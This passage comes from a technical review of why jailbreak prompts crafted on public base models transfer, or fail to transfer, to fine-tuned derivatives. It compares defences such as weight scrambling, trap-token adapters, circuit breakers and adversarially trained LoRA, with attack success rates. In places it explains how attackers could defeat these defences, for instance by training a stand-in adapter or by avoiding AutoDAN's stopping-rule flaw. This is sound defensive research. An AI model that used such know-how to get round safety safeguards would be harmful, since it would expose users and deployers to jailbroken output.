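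Another possibility is that the scrambling didn't fully preserve the base model's function. The eight bases encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers in the attention block's queries and keys. Rescaling cancels out under that rotation only if both numbers in a pair are scaled by the same factor, and the paper's equations leave the rotation out. If the experiments also left it out, the scrambled base was slightly or badly damaged before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning repaired its ordinary skills by changing the model differently than it would have changed an intact base.

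The fine-tuned derivatives performed normally. On GSM8K, the scrambled version of Llama 2 scored 29.3% against 28.3% for the ordinary one, and their losses on unseen test examples were nearly the same. The share of valid Python in its answers to CodeAlpaca tasks fell from 83.1% to 80.0%, and a similar measure for CodeEvol fell from 100% to 96.1%. These differences are too small to suggest serious damage after fine-tuning, but they don't show whether the scrambled model was damaged before it.

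PGP's substitute models might also have contributed to the drop. They are fine-tuned from the public base, so they may be poor guides to which prompts work on a derivative of a scrambled base. In an earlier test on an unscrambled Llama 2 derivative, however, cutting the weight that PGP gives to this guidance from 0.8 to 0.2 lowered its success rate only from 66% to 56%, so bad guidance alone is unlikely to explain the 51-point drop.

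Substitutes scrambled at random didn't restore the attack either. Tan and colleagues let an attacker guess ten scramblings for each of three bases, fine-tune a substitute from each and keep the best result. The attack then succeeded 29.9% of the time on average, compared with 25.3% for plain PGP against the scrambled derivatives of the same three bases. Choosing the best of ten tries would alone produce some of that gain. If rescaling is the true cause, this failure makes sense because a different set of factors would make different weights move furthest.

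Two controls would help most to explain this result. One is to send the prompts to the scrambled base before any fine-tuning, where they should succeed as often as on the public base. The other is to fine-tune one copy after shuffling alone and another after rescaling alone. A run takes about 45 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, so these tests need little compute. White-box attacks on the scrambled derivatives would also show whether they had become harder to jailbreak in general, not only through transferred prompts. Until someone runs these tests, scrambling is a promising defence with an unproven explanation, and the result isn't evidence that weight distance reduces transfer.

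### Similar representations predict transfer better

A good predictor of transfer should at least give the same answer for two models that compute the same function. Weight distance doesn't, but the measure Angell and colleagues used in their study of 20 public chat models does for the scramblings described here, because it is based on which inputs a model treats as similar rather than on the model's weights.

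They gave each model 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and recorded its activations at the end of each instruction, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is

(neighbour links that both models have) / (neighbour links that either model has)

If the two models' 100-entry lists for an instruction share 59 entries, the value is 59/141, or 0.42. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the activations doesn't change the lists. The instructions are all harmless, so the measure doesn't just detect whether both models refuse the same things.

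They measured a jailbreak prompt's strength by sampling ten replies and averaging a judge's scores for how harmful and useful each was. For every pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their score is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 50% is no better than chance.

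The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength predicted its transfer, and this relation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, so some of the tightness may come from that one family. Angell and colleagues show the relation in scatter plots with a fitted line but give no correlation coefficient in the main text, so it is hard to compare with the 0.91 that Demontis and colleagues found for gradient alignment in small image classifiers.

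Their distillation test goes beyond correlation. They trained one model to imitate another, and jailbreaks then transferred better. The student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safety training. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In two other pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came well before the end of one pass through the training data.

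The recipe was close to that of Tan and colleagues. The learning rate was again 0.00001, and batches of 32 would make about 1,785 updates. By the same estimate as before, random steps would move a typical weight by about 0.0004, or less than 3% of its size. Even so, the student's similarity to its teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means it shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours with the teacher, up from 44. At least 15 of every 100 neighbours must therefore have changed, so the student's similarity to its own earlier self was at most about 0.73. Training that barely moves the weights can therefore noticeably reorganise a model's representations if the training data require it.

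This is a better reason than distance to expect some derivatives to lose more inherited jailbreaks than others. One pass of training to imitate a very different model may change more neighbours than any amount of training on harmless data in a style the base already knows. None of the public comparisons of derivatives with their bases reports this similarity, though it would be easy to add because measuring it requires only ordinary prompts.

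*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of Angell and colleagues' study published in 2026, presents shared representations as the source of transfer rather than just a predictor. The distillation test doesn't fully establish this, because the student learned from the teacher's outputs. The two models' answers therefore became more alike along with their activations, and either change could have helped the jailbreaks transfer. Jailbreak success also didn't closely track similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak depends on the whole model.

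### Some prompts survive almost any ordinary fine-tuning

Whether an attack transfers depends partly on how the base model processes the prompt, which is fixed before the owner fine-tunes it. Tan and colleagues crafted GCG prompts on each base and recorded which ones also worked on its derivatives. They then trained a linear classifier to predict which prompts would transfer, using only the base's activations, and tested it on a derivative left out of training. For Llama-2-7B, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more when it used activations from about the fifteenth layer onwards. It did about as well when the left-out derivative was tuned on mathematics and all the others on instruction following or code.

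The classifier sees only the base, so its success implies that survival does not depend mainly on the particular delta. This result fits the margin argument, but the deltas tested are probably all small, and the classifier might do worse on heavily retrained models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what makes a prompt transfer. They studied suffixes, strings of seemingly random text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Their analysis uses the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations along which refusals separate from compliance. Three properties correlated strongly with transfer:

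- how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix
- how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction
- how far the suffix moves them in other directions

Similarity of meaning between requests correlated only weakly with transfer. The first two properties resemble a margin, since they measure how much refusal the attacker has to overcome and how strongly the suffix counteracts it. A small weight change from the owner's training could shift that balance if it makes the derivative more inclined to refuse, while a large one that teaches the model mathematics might not.

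However, a good predictor of transfer isn't always useful for changing it. Tan and colleagues tried steering PGP with different kinds of classifier, trained on the last layer's activations. The most accurate, a nonlinear one, was right 82.7% of the time, but the prompts it guided succeeded only 3% of the time. The linear one was right 77.4% of the time, and its prompts succeeded 69% of the time. Representation similarity and other properties of a delta that track transfer may likewise not be useful for changing it.

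### Output divergence

The remaining candidate ignores the model's internals and compares its replies. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the base and the derivative give to a reply y, then

D = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

D is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, so shuffling or exact rescaling leaves it at zero. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task's inputs, predicted the loss of earlier abilities after fine-tuning better than measures based on weight changes did. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to have a small divergence and lost less of their earlier ability than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

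That study concerned ordinary abilities and didn't test attacks. There is a mathematical link to transfer, but it requires the divergence on the jailbreak prompt itself. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt can differ between the models by at most

√(D/2)

If D is 0.02, a prompt that works 90% of the time on the base must work at least 80% of the time on the derivative. The guarantee weakens as the reply gets longer, because D is summed over all its tokens. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, and the formula then allows a difference of more than 100%, so there is no guarantee. A jailbreak may still work when D is large, for example if the derivative gives the same harmful instructions in a different style.

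Two models with a low average divergence on ordinary inputs can still differ greatly on the few inputs that matter to an attacker. Tan and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs included a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Yet more of the inherited jailbreaks stopped working on these models than on those given only supervised fine-tuning. Since the reinforcement learning came on top of supervised fine-tuning, the comparison doesn't show which method moves a model further. But a reward that favours refusals could greatly change the replies to harmful requests while leaving most other replies, and most of the weights, almost the same.

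## Can a small adapter block transfer if it is trained to?

A small adapter can block attacks developed on the base model if its owner trains it to. In one study, jailbreaks that often broke three public chat models never worked after the researchers added defensive adapters of 2.5 to 13 million weights. But a different defensive adapter stopped less than a quarter of inherited jailbreaks. In image models, adapters that resisted attacks from the base failed once the attacker trained similar adapters, so an adapter that stops old attacks may not stop an attacker who knows about it.

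### What each kind of training rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss L(x) on the owner's own examples. Nothing in that objective depends on how the model responds to an attack, so any change in the response is a side effect. Adversarial training, the standard defence for image models, attacks the model at every step and trains it on the altered examples. To first order, it minimises

L(x) + ε × (sum of the absolute entries of g1)

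where g1 is the input gradient of the model in training. The second term is the extra loss that a white-box attack causes. An attack from the base can't cause more, so reducing this term limits both.

The owner could instead train only on attacks crafted on the base. The second term would then be

ε × g1·sign(g0)

where g0 is the base's gradient. Training can shrink this term by turning g1 away from g0 without making it any smaller. The model would then resist the old attacks but remain as weak as before in other directions. Something like this happened to the speech model that Nafez and colleagues defended, which resisted noise from its public version much better than noise from a stand-in with the same defence. So when an attack from the base fails, the attack may simply be stale.

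### Base-made suffixes fell to zero

*Snare* trains adapters to defend against jailbreak suffixes. The defender picks 100 "trap" tokens that rarely occur in normal text. Training compares random suffixes with copies that have one token replaced by a trap token. The adapter learns to make the trap versions look promising to an attacker's search, while keeping a harmful reply unlikely and a harmless one more likely. The search should then either stall or end on a suffix that a simple filter can recognise. Ordinary instruction data in the training mix helps preserve the model's other abilities.

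All the adapters have rank 8 and change only the query and value matrices. The researchers optimised suffixes on each base model with an attack designed to transfer between models, then tested them on the adapted version.

| Base | Adapter weights | Share of the model | Success on the base | Base-made suffixes on the adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 million | 0.03% | 89% | 0% |
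| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 million | 0.04% | 38% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 13.1 million | 0.10% | 81% | 0% |

*Snare* doesn't count a jailbreak as a success if it contains a trap token, since the filter would catch it. That rule probably makes little difference here, because nothing steers a search on the ordinary base towards those rare tokens. When the researchers ran GCG on the undefended Qwen model, none of the resulting suffixes contained one. The zeros therefore seem to come from attacks that failed rather than from this rule.

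The experiment has no control with an ordinary LoRA adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning alone seems unlikely to explain three zeros, though, because almost half of GCG's successful prompts still worked after full fine-tuning in the tests by Tan and colleagues. A bigger concern is that the researchers trained and tested the adapters on the same 100 harmful questions. They also tried 520 new questions on Llama-3-8B with a random-search attack, which succeeded 0.2% of the time with the adapter and 97% without it. But they optimised the attack suffixes on the adapted model, so this didn't test transfer from the base.

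The adapters may also have changed the weights very little. Their learning rate was 0.000002, a fiftieth of the rate in the earlier LoRA estimate, although training ran for 40 passes over the data. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

### The circuit breaker stopped far fewer prompts

A circuit breaker, another defence that uses LoRA, trains the adapter to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful replies. Tan and colleagues added one to their fine-tuned models and attacked them with PGP prompts made on the public bases. The attack's success rate fell from 69.6% to 54.6% for Llama-2-7B derivatives and from 75.8% to 61.6% for Llama-3-8B derivatives. Across all eight bases the average fell from 75.9% to 58.6%, with reductions of 11 to 27 points.

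Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well as the circuit breaker's more direct intervention when the training data included 1,000 extra examples labelled with the user's intent. Its average was 59.7%.

The attacker in these tests didn't adapt the prompts to the circuit breaker. An attacker who did would probably do at least as well, so the objection about stale attacks makes the result look worse for the defence. Tan and colleagues report no white-box attacks on these models.

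Both studies used Llama-3-8B, so the base model alone can't explain why one adapter blocked every attack and the other blocked so little. The attacks were very different. PGP is designed to keep working after fine-tuning, and its prompts are close enough to normal language that a filter for unnatural text caught none of them. The trap adapters were trained on random suffixes, which are much closer to the attacks they were tested against.

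The trap adapters also cut the average success of hand-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, and of prompts that break up and reword the request from 41% to 8%. On Qwen, those reworded prompts still worked 21% of the time. Specialisation in suffixes therefore isn't the whole explanation. The two studies also judged success differently, since *Snare* counted only replies that fully carried out the harmful request. Neither study ran PGP against a trap adapter, which would be the most useful next test.

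### New attacks on the adapted models

The researchers behind *Snare* also ran five suffix attacks directly on the adapted models. Average success fell from 53% on the bases to 8.3%, counting jailbreaks with trap tokens. Most of the remaining successes came from the same attack that had scored zero from the base:

| Suffixes made on | Tested on | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The base | The base | 69% |
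| The base | The adapted model | 0% |
| The adapted model | The adapted model | 30% |

The adapters did make the models harder to jailbreak with this attack, but some of the protection came from old suffixes no longer working. The paper's comparison lists the last result as zero because all 91 suffixes that succeeded, out of 300, contained a trap token. Those suffixes still jailbreak the model unless its owner runs the filter, which would catch them but also flag about 0.2% of harmless inputs on Qwen and Llama and 5% on Vicuna.

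An outsider doesn't have the adapted model's weights, so the 0% is closer to the risk to an owner who keeps the adapter secret. But the researchers have released their code, and an attacker could use it to train a similar adapter and craft suffixes against that adapter. The researchers don't report testing this.

They did test attackers who knew the defence, but only with GCG on Qwen. One attacker knew all 100 trap tokens and avoided them, another penalised suffixes that contained them, and a third had full knowledge and searched for up to 4,000 steps instead of 500. None succeeded. When all the trap tokens were forbidden, only 1% of the final prompts contained one, so the counting rule could hide at most one success in 100.

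These are real white-box tests, but GCG succeeded only 28% of the time even on the undefended Qwen model, compared with 89% for the transfer-oriented attack and 94% for random search. GCG also follows the gradient over possible tokens, which the adapter has learned to distort. GCG may therefore fail because the gradient is a poor guide, rather than because few working suffixes exist.

Attacks that don't use gradients are more informative here. Random search succeeded 5% of the time on the adapted models, down from an average of 85% on the base models. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation, fell from 46% to 1.3%. But AutoDAN stops as soon as the model gives a reply that isn't a refusal, and the adapter has learned to produce harmless replies that aren't refusals, so 96% to 100% of the successes AutoDAN recorded were false. An attacker who knew this could check whether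 replies are actually harmful and keep searching.

That weakness also affects the study's best control, a plain refusal adapter trained with the same questions, schedule and LoRA settings as the trap adapters. With the plain adapter, AutoDAN's success rate went from 61% to 62% on Qwen, from 29% to 14% on Llama and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna. The trap adapters did much better, so the training objective mattered more than the adapter's size, but some of their advantage came from making AutoDAN's stopping rule misfire.

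### A secret key protected LoRA only from old attacks

The clearest example of stale attacks comes from image classification. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) gave each fine-tuned model a secret key. The key determines how the system shuffles the colour values within each small square block of an image before the model classifies it. They fine-tuned a public vision transformer on shuffled ImageNet images, either fully or with a rank-16 LoRA of 1.38 million weights.

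They then tested two attackers who had neither the private weights nor the key. The first crafted attacks on the public base. The second also knew the method and had the training images, so it guessed a key, used it to fine-tune a stand-in model and crafted attacks on that model. Both attackers used AutoAttack, a strong standard attack suite, and could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels.

| Fine-tuning | Block width in pixels | No attack | Attack from the base | Attack from the stand-in |
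|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.4% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Full | 8 | 82.6% | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| Full | 16 | 82.0% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.9% | 78.7% | 7.6% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

These figures are accuracies, and the same attack reduced the undefended base from 85.1% to zero. The LoRA models lost fewer points than the fully fine-tuned ones to attacks from the base, so they look slightly safer on that test alone. But with blocks 16 pixels wide, attacks from the stand-in broke the LoRA model almost completely and hardly affected the fully fine-tuned one.

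MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully capture the shuffling in the model's first layer. The arithmetic supports this for the largest blocks. The transformer cuts an image into patches 16 pixels wide, each with 768 colour values, and multiplies every patch by the same matrix. Fine-tuning would have to rearrange that matrix's columns to undo the shuffle, a change of nearly full rank. A rank-16 adapter can recover only a few combinations of the original values.

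The most useful combinations may be much the same for every key. If so, LoRA models with different keys would rely on similar features, and a stand-in with the wrong key would still share the target's weaknesses. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, low rank can make a defence easier to copy, even when the defence blocks every attack from the base.

The study used only one LoRA rank. It also didn't run white-box attacks on the defended models, so the fully fine-tuned models' resistance depends on the key and weights staying secret.

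### Adversarial training gives protection that doesn't depend on secrecy

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, started from ordinary vision transformers and trained LoRA-style modules on adversarial examples. At each step they attacked the current model with ten gradient steps and trained only on the altered images. Their own version puts a normalisation step before each low-rank module and adds modules to the layer that reads the image patches and to the classifier head. They then ran white-box attacks on the finished models, changing pixels by up to 8 grey levels. These are the results for a ViT-Base on CIFAR-10:

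| Weights trained | Number | No attack | White-box AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | Not applicable | 98.7% | 0% |
| First layer only | 0.04 million | 41.1% | 15.1% |
| Rank-32 LoRA | 4.7 million | 84.1% | 45.1% |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.9 million | 87.2% | 47.0% |
| Every weight | 85 million | 82.8% | 48.3% |

LoRA gained nearly all the robustness of full fine-tuning while training about 6% as many weights. Raising FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 64 increased its accuracy under attack only slightly, from 45.1% to 47.1%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 42.3% for ordinary LoRA and 47.4% for full fine-tuning.

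Yuan and colleagues did not test attacks from the base model. But AutoAttack is a strong attack and used the adapted model's own weights, so we expect attacks from the base with the same pixel budget to do no more damage. The adapter would then offer some protection even if its weights leaked.

They also checked whether the models resisted attacks only because their gradients were hidden. An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs left the LoRA model with 56.8% accuracy, so it did less damage than AutoAttack. If the gradients had been hidden, it would probably have done more.

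Training the adapter to block transfer lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 12 to 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. The LoRA models still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

### A robust base matters more than the adapter

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, got much worse results from ordinary bases. They adversarially trained LoRA, biases, prompts, inserted adapters and new heads on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. None of these methods reached 20% accuracy under a ten-step white-box attack of up to 8 grey levels. Full fine-tuning did better, but was still well below their results from a robust base.

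The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, whereas Yuan and colleagues also adapted the MLP blocks. Caltech256 has far fewer images per category than CIFAR-10, which gives the adapter less to learn from. In both studies, full fine-tuning was the most robust choice with an ordinary base.

The methods ranked differently when Hua and colleagues used a base that its developers had adversarially pretrained. The table gives accuracy under the same white-box attack, averaged over five datasets. For the robust-head results, they first trained only the classifier head on adversarial images, then continued with the method in the first column.

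| Weights trained | Random starting head | Robust starting head |
|---|---|---|
| New head only | 37.5% | Not applicable |
| LoRA and head | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Every weight | 40.0% | 46.3% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning when the head was random, but full fine-tuning did better when the head was robust. Early in training, a random head sends misleading training signals back through the network, and full fine-tuning can let them damage the base's robust features. The robust head helped most on dog breeds, where it raised accuracy under attack from 24.8% to 45.6% for full fine-tuning and from 39.2% to 46.8% for LoRA, which stayed slightly ahead on that task.

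To measure how much robustness came from the base rather than from adversarial fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust base on ordinary images. On Caltech256, training only a new head this way gave 87% as much robustness as training it adversarially. With full fine-tuning, the equivalent figure was about 1%. Freezing the base preserves its robustness or weakness, so it can help an owner who starts from a robust base but hurts one who starts from a weak base. This fits the low error rates that Zheng and colleagues found in derivatives of an adversarially pretrained base.

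The robustness a model inherits from its base also has limits. The developers of this base had trained it against changes of up to 4 grey levels. On dog breeds, with randomly initialised heads, AutoAttack at that size left the head-only model with 73.5% accuracy and the LoRA model with 63.3%. At 8 levels, the LoRA model, whose adapter had trained on the larger changes, did slightly better than the head-only model, with 32.4% against 30.9%.
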